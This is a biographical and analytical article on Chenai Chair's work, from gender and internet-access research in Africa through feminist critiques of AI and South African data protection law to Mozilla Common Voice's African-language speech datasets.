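# The career of Chenai Chair, from gender and internet research to African-language AI

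## Studying women's phone and internet use in Cape Town and at Research ICT Africa

Chenai Chair is a Zimbabwean social scientist who studies how digital technology affects women and gender-diverse people in Africa. She directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a programme that funds datasets and tools for African languages, and founded My Data Rights, a feminist platform on data and technology. She trained as a sociologist, and her first technology study was of five women in Cape Town and their phones.

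Her professional biographies include almost nothing about her life before university. AfriSIG's *Chenai Chair*, a profile from the African School on Internet Governance, lists her country as Zimbabwe, while GISWatch's *Chenai Chair*, from a series of reports on internet policy, lists South Africa, where she worked. Her degrees are all from the University of Cape Town, but the biographies describe them differently. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's website lists a bachelor's in gender and industrial sociology, an honours degree in labour studies, and a master's in social science offered jointly with the University of Freiburg and Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi. GISWatch and GenderIT's *Chenai Chair*, an author page on a feminist site about internet policy, list a bachelor's in gender studies and industrial relations and a master's specialising in global studies, but no honours degree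 or partner universities. These are probably the same degrees described in more or less detail, since "global studies" is a natural name for a master's taught across three continents.

### Five women and their phones

Chair wrote her master's thesis, *Mobile phones for development* (2014), under the sociologist Johann Maree. Development researchers were arguing that phones could improve poor people's lives, and she wanted to see how far this was true for women in the informal sector. She chose five women deliberately rather than at random: two hairdressers, two sellers of cooked meat, and the owner of a shebeen, an informal bar. Four of the five were their household's main breadwinner. The women worked in three Cape Town townships. Chair also wrote an article on the research for the *South African Labour Bulletin*. *Using mobile phones for business* (2014) names Khayelitsha and Philippi and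 describes the method as interviews and observation.

In Chair's scheme, a woman needs four resources to benefit from a phone: physical (the handset and its functions), digital (relevant information she can reach with it), human (literacy and skills) and social (people who know and trust her). The type of handset divided the women most sharply. Those with internet-capable phones used Facebook and WhatsApp to advertise their services and pass on local information, while those with basic phones relied on calls, texts and word of mouth. None of the women searched the web for business information. Satisfied customers passed a woman's number to their friends, which worked because people already knew each other. One woman, who no longer went from house to house collecting debts, said, "I just buy airtime. And when I call them they know".

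A better phone would not have solved most of the women's difficulties. They traded in cash in areas with a lot of crime, and none had taken up mobile money, which was by then popular in East Africa. All five were on MTN, one of the most expensive networks at the time, and those with internet phones did not buy the cheaper data bundles. They kept no records, so Chair could not tell whether their calls had brought in more money. In her thesis abstract, Chair is more positive and reports that the women improved their businesses and their quality of life. Her five interviews are good evidence of how the women used their phones, but without accounts they are weak evidence of what the women earned by using them.

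Years later, in TechCabal's *For sociologist, Chenai Chair, tech isn't just tech*, Chair recalled two more observations from Khayelitsha. Younger relatives, who were better with the technology, ran household businesses for their elders, and men often dictated how women used phones that the women had bought themselves. Neither point is in the thesis abstract or the *Labour Bulletin* article, so both come from her memory of the fieldwork, but the research she did next includes similar accounts that are better documented.

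### Research ICT Africa

Chair signed the 2014 article as an intern at Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town institute on digital policy, where she started out collecting data on mobile prices. By September 2015 she was a researcher there. She later also handled communications and evaluations, first as an officer and then as manager. Africa Portal's *Chenai Chair* lists eight publications between March 2016 and January 2019. The four from 2016 cover the supply side of the market: messaging apps that undercut phone companies, public Wi-Fi, prepaid deals and free data.

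Among her mentors from those years she names Alison Gillwald, who edited the institute's policy papers, and three feminists from the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network for internet rights: Emilar Vushe Gandhi, Jan Moolman and Jac sm Kee. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Chair, Chenai*, she attended the African School on Internet Governance as a fellow and later returned as faculty, and she took part in the fellowship programme of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. In 2015 she joined the Africa Gender and Internet Governance Exchange, a programme that brought women and queer activists into policy meetings. She told the Association for Progressive Communications that she hoped to bring African evidence into those meetings and to leave with a network. Such a network had been hard to find. She said on a frayintermedia podcast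 that gender in tech was often a matter of "giving every woman a pink phone".

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, commissioned her first large study of users, *Internet Use Barriers and User Strategies* (2017). In November 2016 researchers held 41 focus groups with 409 people in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Eleven groups were for women only and nine for men only. The study mainly addressed the concern that Facebook's Free Basics, which let customers of some phone companies open selected websites at no charge, would lock people into those few sites. Chair found no new users who had gone online because of it. Many people had never heard of Free Basics or did not trust it, and people used free data as one of several ways to save money, along with night-time bundles, spare SIM cards and a neighbour's Wi-Fi.

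Chair concluded that gender limited how much women used the internet more than whether they could get access to it. A Kenyan internet user from the edge of a city said that a woman in a village would not go to a cybercafé even if she wanted to, because at seven in the evening people expected her to be at home cooking and seeing to the cows. Some rural women had partners who refused to let them use Facebook. When a man in a mixed South African group asked what married people could want on WhatsApp, the women replied that men and women were suspicious of each other. Men who received unwanted advances found them irritating and blocked the sender, while one woman changed her phone number. Another woman, in rural Kenya, said of the "bad" pictures on Facebook, "This makes women to just opt out even when they want". Some Kenyan women had their children teach them to use the internet, which resembles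 what Chair remembered about the younger relatives in Khayelitsha.

Focus groups cannot show how common these experiences are, and Chair has acknowledged other gaps in the study. When a participant said she had gone offline for the sake of her relationship, the researchers did not ask how much power her partner had over the decision. The study also did not cover people who identify as neither men nor women.

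In *Youth, Deprivation and the Internet in Africa*, Chair and De Lannoy (2018) used a survey alongside focus groups. Research ICT Africa's After Access survey was nationally representative in seven African countries. The 33 focus groups included 325 people aged 15 to 24 in Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. Chair and De Lannoy argued that surveys can show what people do and sometimes how, but seldom why.

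The survey showed that many young people were not digital natives. Among those aged 20 to 24, 42% in Nigeria had ever used the internet, compared with 23% in Tanzania and under 8% in Rwanda, where only a quarter of that age group knew what the internet was. Unpaid housework was the main activity of 54% of Tanzanian women in their early twenties and of fewer than 2% of the men.

Among Rwandan internet users aged 20 to 24, 94% of women and 13% of men named lack of time as a limitation. But the survey reached only 140 Rwandans of that age, and if under 8% of them were online, the comparison rests on about eleven people. The focus groups are better evidence. Young women in Rwanda described chores that kept them at home and parents who feared that a daughter who left would end up a prostitute. A Nigerian mother would not buy her daughter a phone in case it spoiled her. In Tanzania, rural families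 thought a girl's schooling was a poor investment, since she might soon marry or become pregnant. Young women also described what they gained from the internet, above all seeing other women who had succeeded.

About a third of the same few Rwandan users also complained that there was too little content in their own language, and a young man in rural Rwanda said he could do far more online if it were in Kinyarwanda. Chair and De Lannoy recommended affordable devices and information "in a language that they speak and understand", which is close to what Chair works on now.

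### What a gender gap measures

Most reports on women and the internet lead with a single percentage, which can mean several things. If 50% of men and 40% of women are online, the gap is ten percentage points. Measured against the men's rate, (50 − 40) ÷ 50, women are 20% less likely than men to be online. Measured against the women's rate, (50 − 40) ÷ 40, men are 25% more likely than women to be online. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, uses the men's rate and reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet. The same report puts the gap in Sub-Saharan Africa at 26%, according to TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026).

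The choice between the men's rate and the women's rate as the base matters more as the gap grows. Research ICT Africa put Rwanda's gap in internet use at 62%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, 38 women are online for every 100 men if that is a share of the men's rate, but there would be about 62 if it were a share of the women's rate.

The gender gap in internet use can look larger in urban or in rural areas, depending on how it is measured. In *Understanding gender barriers in internet access and use* (2019), a set of slides for a United Nations workshop, Chair drew on the wider After Access survey, which included 28,900 face-to-face interviews in 18 developing countries. One of her tables shows that 22% of men and 12% of women in rural areas had ever used the internet, compared with 52% of men and 35% of women in urban areas. The urban gap is larger in percentage points (17 against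 10), but the rural gap is larger relative to the men's rate (45% against 33%).

The percentage gap, however it is calculated, also leaves out restrictions on how women use their phones. For South Africa, Chair's slides give a gap of 12% in internet use and minus 4% in phone ownership, the latter meaning that women were slightly more likely than men to own a phone. But a woman counts as an owner even if her husband decides when she may use her phone, or if she stays off WhatsApp at night to avoid a quarrel. The reasons people give for being offline can also mislead. In Kenya, 24% of women and 29% of men chose "no interest / not useful", and a woman whose partner objects to Facebook might well choose that answer.

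Unlike interviews, surveys can show how widespread a barrier is. In the same Kenyan figures, 35% of women and 16% of men said that not knowing what the internet was kept them from using it. In Rwanda, 51% of women and 35% of men lacked a device.

### From gender research to feminist research

In *Gender and Internet Governance in Africa* (NGO Pulse, 2015), Chair cited a finding by Gillwald and two colleagues, based on surveys in 12 African countries, that men and women with similar income and schooling had similar access to the internet. Women trailed because more of them were poor, rural and without much education. This could mean that the whole gap is a matter of poverty, in which case cheaper services for the poor would also do the most for women.

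In Research ICT Africa's *Walking the talk* (2019), Chair described an apparent policy paradox in Rwanda and argued for going "beyond sex and numbers". Gender equality was in the constitution, women could inherit land on the same terms as men, girls were as likely as boys to attend school, and the government was promoting the internet. Yet only 9% of people were online, and the gender gap was 62%. Formal equality and government promotion had not been enough to close that gap. This doesn't refute the poverty account, since 62% is a raw gap and women's lower incomes might explain a good deal of it.

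Her alternative was feminist research, which she had once assumed was the same as gender research. She worked out the difference in a letter to her younger self for GenderIT. As a gender researcher, she had put questions about men and women into her surveys and looked for differences in the answers. She came to see that a feminist researcher studies power, including her own power over the people she interviews, and treats gender as one of several things that shape a person's position. Chair took this last point from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality, in which disadvantages based on characteristics such as race and sex combine.

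In practice, this means writing consent forms in the language people use at the site and telling participants what the project can and cannot do for them. The researcher asks whether the community shares her question, and she brings the findings back to them. An African who studies another African country is still an outsider with a degree and an institution behind her. Chair herself raised the objection that careful researchers already do all this under ethics codes. She replied that researchers also have to examine their own biases and start from the participants' point of view instead of imposing categories on them. She left open whether to use the word "feminist" when asking officials for a permit, since they accept "gender" more readily.

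Chair continued to use statistics. The Rwanda project, which ran from May 2019 to March 2021, combined statistics and interviews in partnership with the University of Rwanda's Centre of Gender Studies. She stayed on the project after she moved to the World Wide Web Foundation, and she later applied the feminist approach to research on AI.

Research ICT Africa has since returned to interviews on a far larger scale. Its After Access gender study, summarised in ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap* (2026), covers Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, with more than 1,000 in-depth interviews and focus groups at 18 sites. The participants were adolescent girls, teachers, health workers and women in business or collectives. The study again found husbands who control phones and women who ration their data, so what Chair remembered from one township is not unique to it. It also covers disability, which her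 2017 groups had barely discussed. An elderly South African woman told them her eyesight kept her off the internet, but nobody followed it up. Because all the participants were women and girls, the study cannot show how far men face the same barriers.

For Ghana, *Bridging the gender digital divide* (Dwolatzky and Ijasan, 2026) drew on 162 of these interviews and three focus groups. Women there relied on male relatives for technical help, and parents restricted girls' access more than boys'. Research ICT Africa found that only one of the 18 priority areas in Ghana's national technology policy directly addressed gender equity.

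## Women's rights online and a feminist study of AI and privacy

By October 2019 Chair had two posts, one on women's access to the internet and one on AI. *Deepening our understanding of the digital gender divide* (Brudvig, Chair and Sambuli, 2019) announced a four-country survey by the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. Chair signed the announcement as the Foundation's research manager for gender and digital rights, and she still had that title when Mozilla publicised her AI study in late 2020. The Foundation closed in 2024, after its founders concluded that many other groups were now working on access to the web.

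Her second post was a Mozilla fellowship in technology policy. Otieno (2019) congratulated her that September in *Mozilla Fellows 2020*, a message to a mailing list for African internet users. Mozilla set the term at ten months, from October 2019 to July 2020, but during the pandemic the Mozilla Foundation let fellows stay until the end of 2020. Chair's report came out in November, so she may well have stayed on. Around the new year, the foundation listed her as a former fellow.

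### Women's Rights Online

In 2015 the Web Foundation found that women in poor parts of nine cities were 50% less likely than men to use the internet. It published a follow-up, *Women's Rights Online* (2020), in October 2020. Researchers surveyed almost 10,000 women and men in Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and Uganda, ran focus groups, and interviewed officials and people from civil society. The Spanish summary, *Derechos de la mujer en línea* (2020), credits Chair, Ingrid Brudvig and Calum Cameron with leading the work. A colleague, Eve Kraicer, said in the Internet Governance Forum's *Safe Digital Spaces* (2020) that Chair led much of the Foundation's research on women online.

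Worldwide, men were 21% more likely than women to be online, and in the least developed countries they were 52% more likely. In Uganda they were 43% more likely. The Foundation measures the gap relative to the women's rate, so Ugandan women were about 30% less likely than men to be online. The gaps were much smaller in the other three countries, at 5.8% in Ghana, 1% in Colombia and close to zero in Indonesia.

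The small gaps grew when the researchers measured the quality of access. To have "meaningful connectivity", a person needs regular access, a suitable device, enough data and a fast connection. By that standard the gap was 17% in Colombia and 14% in Ghana. It excludes a woman who borrows a slow phone at weekends, whom the basic count includes as an internet user. The results in these two countries fit Chair's earlier conclusion that gender limits use more than access, but in Uganda a great many women still had no access at all.

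Cost and a lack of skills were the main barriers to internet use. Among people who were offline, 22% blamed the price of data, and a quarter of those online said the price limited how much they used. Half of the rural women who were offline said they did not know how to use the internet. The Foundation compares this with 45% for another group, identified as urban women on the English page and rural men in the Spanish summary. If the Spanish version is right, rural men lacked the skills nearly as often as rural women, and a training programme for women alone would miss many of the people who need it.

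Among people who were online, men were 29% more likely than women to comment on political, social or economic issues, 29% more likely to sell or advertise something, and 22% more likely to publish a blog post. Women worried more than men about their private messages, home addresses and medical information. 54% of women and 47% of men said they would not let companies use their data at all. People in the focus groups complained that they had to accept all of a company's terms or go without the service, and that most people did not read the terms because they were so complex.

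In an interview with the Web Foundation, Chair connected women's fear with their silence online. For a woman, she said, "the moment you speak up, people will question your right to speak up". The survey shows that women worry more and post less, but not that worry is the reason. Women also had worse connections, and Chair named lower education and income as common reasons for being offline.

To address these gaps, the report recommended that governments collect and publish separate figures for men and women, which fewer than half of countries did for internet use, and aim for meaningful connectivity instead of basic access alone. It also called for digital skills training, support for women who make technology and local content, and better protection of women's privacy. In the interview, Chair added that companies had to answer for what they did, and that governments, companies and citizens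 all had work to do.

### Asking activists about AI

Chair examined privacy in much more depth in her fellowship study, *My Data Rights*. She asked what a data protection law would need in order to protect people from gendered harms caused by AI, and how civil society could help bring about such a law. She focused on South Africa and on the model law of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), whose 16 member states can use the model when drafting their own laws.

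Her book chapter on the research, *Gendered digital inequalities*, describes ten interviews with people from technical, academic and legal backgrounds, and a survey of 25 activists working on gender and sexual justice. She found the activists by snowball sampling, in which participants lead the researcher to others. Following the feminist approach she had worked out earlier, she showed participants a draft of the paper and let them withdraw consent even then.

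Chair first collected examples of harm. Airport body scanners were more likely to flag some bodies as threats, and face recognition software had misidentified famous Black women, including Michelle Obama and Serena Williams. (The Mozilla Foundation appears to have merged these two examples in its summary, which mentions face recognition that misidentifies "non-normative bodies".) People had used AI to make fake pornographic videos, mostly of women. Advertising systems had shown better-paid jobs to men, and Amazon had built a hiring tool biased against women. Other examples were anti-gay adverts aimed at users of gay platforms, and digital assistants with female voices and submissive replies.

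Chair acknowledged that nearly all of these cases came from Europe and the United States. Very little research existed on such harms in Africa, so she turned the cases into five scenarios and asked the activists how each might play out in South Africa.

| Scenario | Answers from the 25 activists |
|---|---|
| Collection of personal data | 24 worried about who would have access to it, 22 about its use, 21 about where it would be stored |
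| Profiling for targeted adverts | All knew about it |
| Biased job adverts and hiring tools | Half knew about it, 18 worried about it, 22 thought it important for South Africa |
| Surveillance cameras and face recognition | 20 feared for their privacy, 16 thought cameras useful against crime |
| Exposure of sexual orientation or location | All knew about it, 24 worried and wanted to know what to do |

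One activist in the study used social media to work with people seeking abortions, so a leak could expose them to stigma. Another participant reported that women who searched for abortion services seemed to get adverts for illegal providers. Activists also feared that camera software would mark out Black people in wealthy areas as criminals. Five people brought up racial and gender discrimination in financial services, and one of them expected an algorithm to reject applicants from townships and rural areas because of where they lived.

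These are informed guesses by people who know the communities concerned, and they can't show how often any of this happens. The activists' networks and the scenarios probably raised the level of concern, which makes it more notable that 16 of the 25 saw some use for the cameras.

Chair's recommendations fall into four areas:

- **Policy and regulation:** laws that fit the local context and allow for later developments in AI, bodies to oversee AI systems, and test cases in court over gendered harms.
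- **Research:** case studies of AI's effects on marginalised groups, and public registers of where organisations use it.
- **Public awareness:** campaigns for different groups, and safe places where gender and sexual minorities can learn about AI and raise concerns.
- **The technical community:** developers who explain their systems to the public, design for privacy from the start, and involve civil society in writing ethical guidelines.

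In the chapter she also asked for impact assessments that consider gender, and for explanations of automated decisions, especially in finance. She wanted the organisations that collect data to take responsibility for making its use understandable. The research recommendation is the most urgent of the four because African cases are missing, and a court or legislator would want local evidence before acting on the others.

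### How well the criticism of POPIA holds up

According to Mozilla's summary, POPIA, South Africa's data protection law, had significant gaps on AI. Mozilla also wrongly dated the law to "close to two decades ago". Parliament passed the Act in 2013, as Chair's chapter states, and most of it took effect in July 2020, with organisations given a year to comply. Mozilla may have had the drafting in mind, since South Africa's Law Reform Commission began work on a privacy law in about 2000. The Act's rule on automated decisions closely follows the wording of a 1995 European directive.

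That rule, section 71, covers more than the summary suggests. An organisation may not make a decision about someone solely by automated profiling if the decision has legal consequences or affects the person substantially. The section mentions profiles of creditworthiness, work performance, location and health. Decisions about contracts are exempt if the person gets what she asked for, or if the organisation lets her contest the decision and tells her enough about "the underlying logic" to do so. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, she can therefore use section 71 to contest the refusal.

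Several of the harms Chair lists fall outside section 71. If a manager looks at the software's score before rejecting a job applicant, the company can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. A woman who never sees an advert for a better-paid job has received no decision, and she cannot know what she missed. Chair thought section 71 important, and asked for assessments and public reports from organisations that use automated systems. Such reports would help in these cases because they do not depend on a victim knowing enough to complain. She also pointed out that section 69 restricts unsolicited electronic marketing but not the profiling behind targeted adverts.

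Her criticism on gender needs some qualification. Section 26 bans the use of "special" personal information, including race, health, biometric data and sex life, unless an exception applies. Gender is not on that list, but the Act's general definition of personal information includes gender, sex, pregnancy and sexual orientation, so they have the ordinary protection. Chair's comparison of the two laws includes sexual orientation in that definition but leaves out gender. She was also right that the Act refers to people as "he" or "she". This wording leaves out non-binary people, but the Act still protects them because it covers any identifiable living person.

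Moving gender onto the special list would make discrimination harder to detect. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, someone has to know which applicants are women, and the first recommendation of *Women's Rights Online* was to collect more data of this kind. POPIA's exception for research and statistics would ease the problem, but an employer checking its own software might not be sure it qualifies.

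The SADC model law shows why a data protection law should not be judged by its list of categories alone. Chair (2021), in *Does data protection safeguard against gender-based risks in Southern Africa?*, compared it with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The GDPR specially protects data on sex life and sexual orientation but does not list gender, while the SADC model lists both gender and sex life. However, the SADC model also lets certain organisations process data on people's sex lives for the "evaluation, guidance and treatment" of those whose sexual conduct is an offence. In countries that criminalise gay sex or sex work, this could permit files on the people who most need protection. Chair had found no earlier criticism of the clause from digital rights or queer groups, nor any gendered analysis of the model law. The clause is probably her most useful legal finding,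 because a state could copy it into its own law.

Chair's other main objection is that AI can harm people through data that no longer identifies anyone. POPIA does not apply to information once nobody can trace it to a person. A company can use such data to learn which shopping habits go with pregnancy, then apply the pattern to a particular customer. The Act arguably applies again at that point, because the company is making a guess about an identifiable woman. The Act helps much less when a system disadvantages a whole neighbourhood without singling anyone out.

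She also doubted that clicking "yes" amounts to consent when one side has most of the power. People who need a social grant can hardly refuse to hand over their data, and in South Africa this had led to the exploitation of recipients' data in a case involving the contractor Cash Paymaster Services. POPIA relies on consent less than she suggested, since section 11 also allows processing for contracts, legal duties and an organisation's legitimate interests. That hardly helps grant recipients, because an agency may be able to use their data whether they agree or not. *Beneficial Visibility*, a paper on the same grants, adds that women have to appear in the state's data to get essential services, so a right to be let alone is not enough for them. Chair's framework allows for this, because she wrote of people's choice to be visible as well as their choice not to be.

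Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2020. The grace period ended in mid-2021, which resolved one activist's complaint that the regulator could not yet enforce the law. Since December 2021 the Cybercrimes Act has made it an offence to send an intimate image of someone without their consent. The Act's definition includes simulated images, so it covers the deepfakes that Chair had found missing from data protection law. In April 2025 the Information Regulator changed its rules so that people can object free of charge, including by text message or WhatsApp, to the use of their data.

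AI policy has produced less that a person could use. The national AI policy framework that the communications department published in August 2024 set out aims but put no duties on banks or employers. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*, Davis and Trott (2024) were still looking to data protection law for ways to regulate AI. They shared Chair's doubts about consent, warning that AI systems can undermine it by collecting personal information in covert and complex ways.

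### AI for growth

Chair's legal criticism rests on an argument about what governments want AI for. South Africa had set up a commission on the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular term for growth through automation and AI, and planned to teach children coding and robotics from the age of six. In *Reframing South Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution (4thIR) conversation for data rights*, written during her fellowship, Chair objected that officials assumed growth would bring jobs and paid little attention to who would get them. South African women's monthly earnings were about 70% of men's. If a lender trains software on past decisions that excluded women, the software will probably exclude them too, but faster and while appearing neutral.

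The most serious objection to studying AI in Africa is that a government with little money might reasonably connect people first and worry about algorithms later, particularly when most of the known harms come from richer countries. In 2019, by the figures in Chair's chapter, only 37% of men and 20% of women in Africa used the internet. Chair asked herself in 2020 whether AI was worth studying there. The pandemic persuaded her that governments had to deal with both internet access and algorithms, because states and companies were collecting health and location data on a huge scale while the digital divide was still open. Some women were reportedly stalked after they gave their details for contact tracing.

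Chair's answer works well for data collection, since people can end up in a database without ever going online, but it is weaker on AI itself. Someone who reads a contact-tracing form can use it to stalk a person without any algorithm, so a ministry could respond with better rules on records and leave AI for later. Her lending example gives a better reason to act early, because a biased system is easier to fix before banks and employers depend on it. She wanted South Africa's plan for growth to include protection from discrimination and people's control over their data.

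### From a report to a platform

Chair published the study on its own website, mydatarights.africa, along with her list of harms and a survey of AI projects in South Africa. Other researchers could use her working material as well as her conclusions, and she had somewhere to put later work. *Feminist data protection*, the introduction to a collection of journal articles, cites her 2020 study as one of several signs of an "incipient, albeit oftentimes timid, awareness" that privacy needs a different approach.

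Her next projects examined how feminists could use data and resist its misuse. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (Iyer, Chair and Achieng, 2021) studied how African feminist movements use data and argued that it can help them challenge those in power. Neema Iyer had also worked on the Ugandan part of *Women's Rights Online*. *Where My Data At?* (Chair and Mhaka, 2022) returned to privacy under the My Data Rights name and asked African feminists to imagine how they might resist the processing of their data. One of its themes was how people experience data and privacy in their own bodies. This idea came from the 2020 study, where Chair had criticised the legal term "data subject" for treating data as separate from the person.

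By August 2024, in Civic Tech in Africa's *A feminist approach to data privacy* (2024), Chair was presenting the platform as a general resource on data rights and advising developers to build technology with the communities that would use it. She still argued that African countries should write data laws for their own circumstances instead of adopting a single model. In 2025 TechCabal described My Data Rights as a feminist platform that collects open resources on technology and society. Chair was running it alongside her job at the Masakhane African Languages Hub and preparing new leaders to take over.

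## Voice data and grants at the Mozilla Foundation

A few months after her fellowship, Chair returned to the Mozilla Foundation to work on speech technology in African languages. She helped to fund the technology, after mostly studying what other people made. The foundation's May 2021 announcement, *Mozilla Common Voice Receives $3.4 Million Investment*, lists her as special advisor on Africa, one of the posts the investment would help to fill. She joined the team behind Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech, and was the contact for volunteers with questions about its new Kiswahili programme, according to Mozilla's *Announcing Partnership to Grow Kiswahili Data Set*.

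She became a senior program officer between March and August 2022. In early March, the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice Announces $400,000 in Awards for Kiswahili Voice Technologies* (2022) listed her as a consultant, while a news report, *Mozilla Common Voice Launches Grant for Kiswahili Language Voice Tech*, still listed her as a special advisor. She had the new title by 24 August, when Abuya (2022) reported the award winners in *Eight Startups Grab Mozilla’s KES 48 Million Kiswahili Voice Technologies Grant*. In that role she led Common Voice's work on African languages, mainly in East Africa, and coordinated the Africa Innovation Mradi, Mozilla's programme of grants, fellowships and research in Africa.

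### Trustworthy AI and the Mradi

Mozilla borrowed the term "trustworthy AI" from a European expert group. The Mozilla Foundation defines it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and takes account of accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Its strategy focused on consumer products, including search engines, social media, and software for lending and hiring. The foundation left state surveillance and police face recognition largely to other groups, and acknowledged that many of its examples came from Europe and the United States.

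The definition assumes that people can use the technology. In 2021 Alexa, Siri and Google Home supported no native African languages, so a farmer who spoke only Kinyarwanda could not use them, however accountable their makers were. Chair told CIO Africa, in *Mozilla Working on Kiswahili Voice Assistants Across Six African Countries*, that most information was probably in English, and that people who could not read it might understand it in their own language.

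The Mradi was meant to build support for trustworthy AI in East and Southern Africa. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Announces Seven Africa Mradi Research Grantees* (2024) lists its four parts as grants, support for leaders, meetings, and research. In November 2022 the team opened its first round of grants, the In Real Life Fund, which offered African non-profits $15,000, $25,000 or $50,000 for work on technology and social justice. Chair sat on the selection panel. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Reflections on Africa Mradi’s Intersectional Grantmaking*, the team kept the theme broad so that applicants could set the priorities. This brought in varied projects, but some did not fit. The team also later thought its exclusion of companies was worth reconsidering.

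In January 2024 Mozilla gave seven research projects a total of just over $60,000 to study AI's effects on African communities. Chair had found hardly any African evidence on this subject for *My Data Rights*. The grants were roughly $9,000 each, so they could pay only for small studies. The Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* now lists the Mradi among its past programmes.

### How recordings train speech recognition

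Common Voice supplies matched pairs of sound and text. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, describe how volunteers make them and how developers use them:

1. Speakers of a language translate the website and gather at least 5,000 sentences that are free of copyright.
2. Volunteers read the sentences aloud from the screen and record themselves.
3. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. Two votes in favour make it valid and two against make it invalid, so nobody needs more than three listeners.
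4. Mozilla publishes the recordings under a licence called CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose. It divides the valid ones into sets for training, tuning and testing, with each speaker in only one set.
5. Developers train a model to turn sound into letters. During training, the model's output is scored against the real sentence, and small adjustments to the model reduce the error. The developers then test it on speakers it has never processed.

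The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a transcript of a ten-word sentence has one wrong word and leaves out another, the rate is 20%. Ardila and colleagues counted errors in characters instead, because languages differ in how much meaning a single word can carry. The Kiswahili word *ninakupenda* means "I love you", so the word error rate would count the whole phrase as wrong if one letter were wrong.

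They also tested whether they could manage with less data by copying part of a model trained on English and retraining it on another language. Across twelve languages, this lowered the character error rate by about six percentage points on average. It helped most where recordings were scarce. For Chuvash, a language of Russia with only about 1,000 training clips, the rate fell from 48% to 27%. For Kabyle, an Algerian language with 43,000 clips, it fell by less than one point, to 25%. The remaining error rates were far too high for a useful product.

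A good general model needs much more speech. In *Creating community-driven datasets*, a review for the German development agency GIZ, Krewer (2023) calls for 2,000 hours of checked recordings from at least 1,000 people, reading a total of 1.8 million sentences. At about four seconds per sentence, each needs to be read only once. Smaller collections can be enough for some languages or for a narrow purpose. Chair was one of Krewer's interviewees and also checked the text, so the review is an informed account from inside the project rather than an independent evaluation.

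### From Kinyarwanda to Kiswahili

The Kiswahili programme was modelled on earlier work in Kinyarwanda. By late 2019 volunteers had recorded about an hour of Kinyarwanda. After a hackathon in Kigali that year, the start-up Digital Umuganda, named after Rwanda's monthly day of community work, began to organise contributors. By May 2021 it had collected more than 1,700 hours from over 840 people. Krewer found that checkers had rejected more than half of the early recordings because of background noise, bad microphones or people misusing the record button.

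Mozilla's main example of a use for the data was Mbaza, a COVID-19 information chatbot. People could use it in Kinyarwanda, English or French through simple phone messages without an internet connection, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Mbaza COVID-19 Chatbot*. Digital Umuganda's *Challenges & opportunities in building & accessing AI services in Rwanda* reports more than 2.2 million users and 14 million answered questions. These numbers show that Rwandans wanted the information, but they are weak evidence for speech recognition. When Mbaza had 580,000 users, the European Commission's *Mbaza chatbot* still listed voice conversation as a feature of the next version.

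The $3.4 million for Kiswahili came from the Gates Foundation, GIZ, and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. About 100 million people speak the language in at least six countries. Chair told the Good News Network that the next step was to build communities of contributors, so that Common Voice did not end up with "the same issues that other technology platforms have". Work on other African languages was to follow.

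Three fellows did much of the work. Kathleen Siminyu, a language-technology researcher, was to help develop the dataset and build transcription models for farming and finance. Rebecca Ryakitimbo recruited speakers of different genders, ages, regions and accents. Britone Mwasaru had run technology at Swahilipot Hub, a technology and arts centre in Mombasa. After three months they had two hours of speech from just over 40 people, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Maendeleo*. By March 2023 the total was 900 hours.

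Growth has been slow since then. The table compares the March 2026 Kinyarwanda and Kiswahili releases of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

| | Kinyarwanda | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Hours recorded | 2,384 | 1,064 |
| Hours validated | 2,002 | 392 |
| Speakers | 1,181 | 1,518 |
| Sentences | 1,404,885 | 140,486 |
| Clips from women | 33% | 37% |
| Clips from men | 57% | 34% |
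| Clips with no gender given | 10% | 29% |

Kinyarwanda has reached Krewer's mark of 2,000 checked hours, while Kiswahili has about a fifth of that. Kiswahili is mainly short of people to listen to the clips, more than half of which have too few votes to be accepted or rejected. Krewer had warned that volunteers were less keen on checking than on recording, and recommended a trained core team of checkers, who would also know not to mark a dialect as a mistake.

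The Kiswahili dataset also has too few different sentences. Mozilla's standard training set leaves out repeated readings of the same sentence, which is probably why it has only about 68 hours of speech for Kiswahili, compared with about 1,400 for Kinyarwanda. Developers can still train on the other validated clips, but repeated readings are less useful for training than recordings of different sentences.

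Researchers use the recordings. *Edge-Based Speech Transcription and Synthesis for Kinyarwanda and Swahili Languages* (2025) used only 256 clips across both languages. In *A curated crowdsourced dataset of Luganda and Swahili speech for text-to-speech synthesis* (2025), Katumba, Kagumire and colleagues used only validated recordings by women to create a dataset intended to help developers make artificial voices.

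### Recruiting women's voices

Most volunteers on projects like this are young men from cities who are comfortable with technology. A model trained mainly on their recordings will make more mistakes with women's voices. Fewer women could contribute because they had less access to devices and data, a problem familiar from Chair's earlier research.

Ryakitimbo wrote a Gender Action Plan for the programme with help from Chair and other colleagues. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the plan had four objectives: a community of contributors that included women and gender-diverse people, diverse recordings, models that worked for them, and products that met their needs. The team ran workshops for women and held "feminist write-a-thons", where people wrote sentences for others to record. In March 2023 the Mozilla Foundation invited Kiswahili essays about outstanding local women, with a first prize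 of $450 (*Common Voice Announces “Wanawake Mashujaa” Writing Competition for International Women’s Day*, 2023). A writing competition, possibly this one, supplied almost a quarter of the checked Kiswahili sentences.

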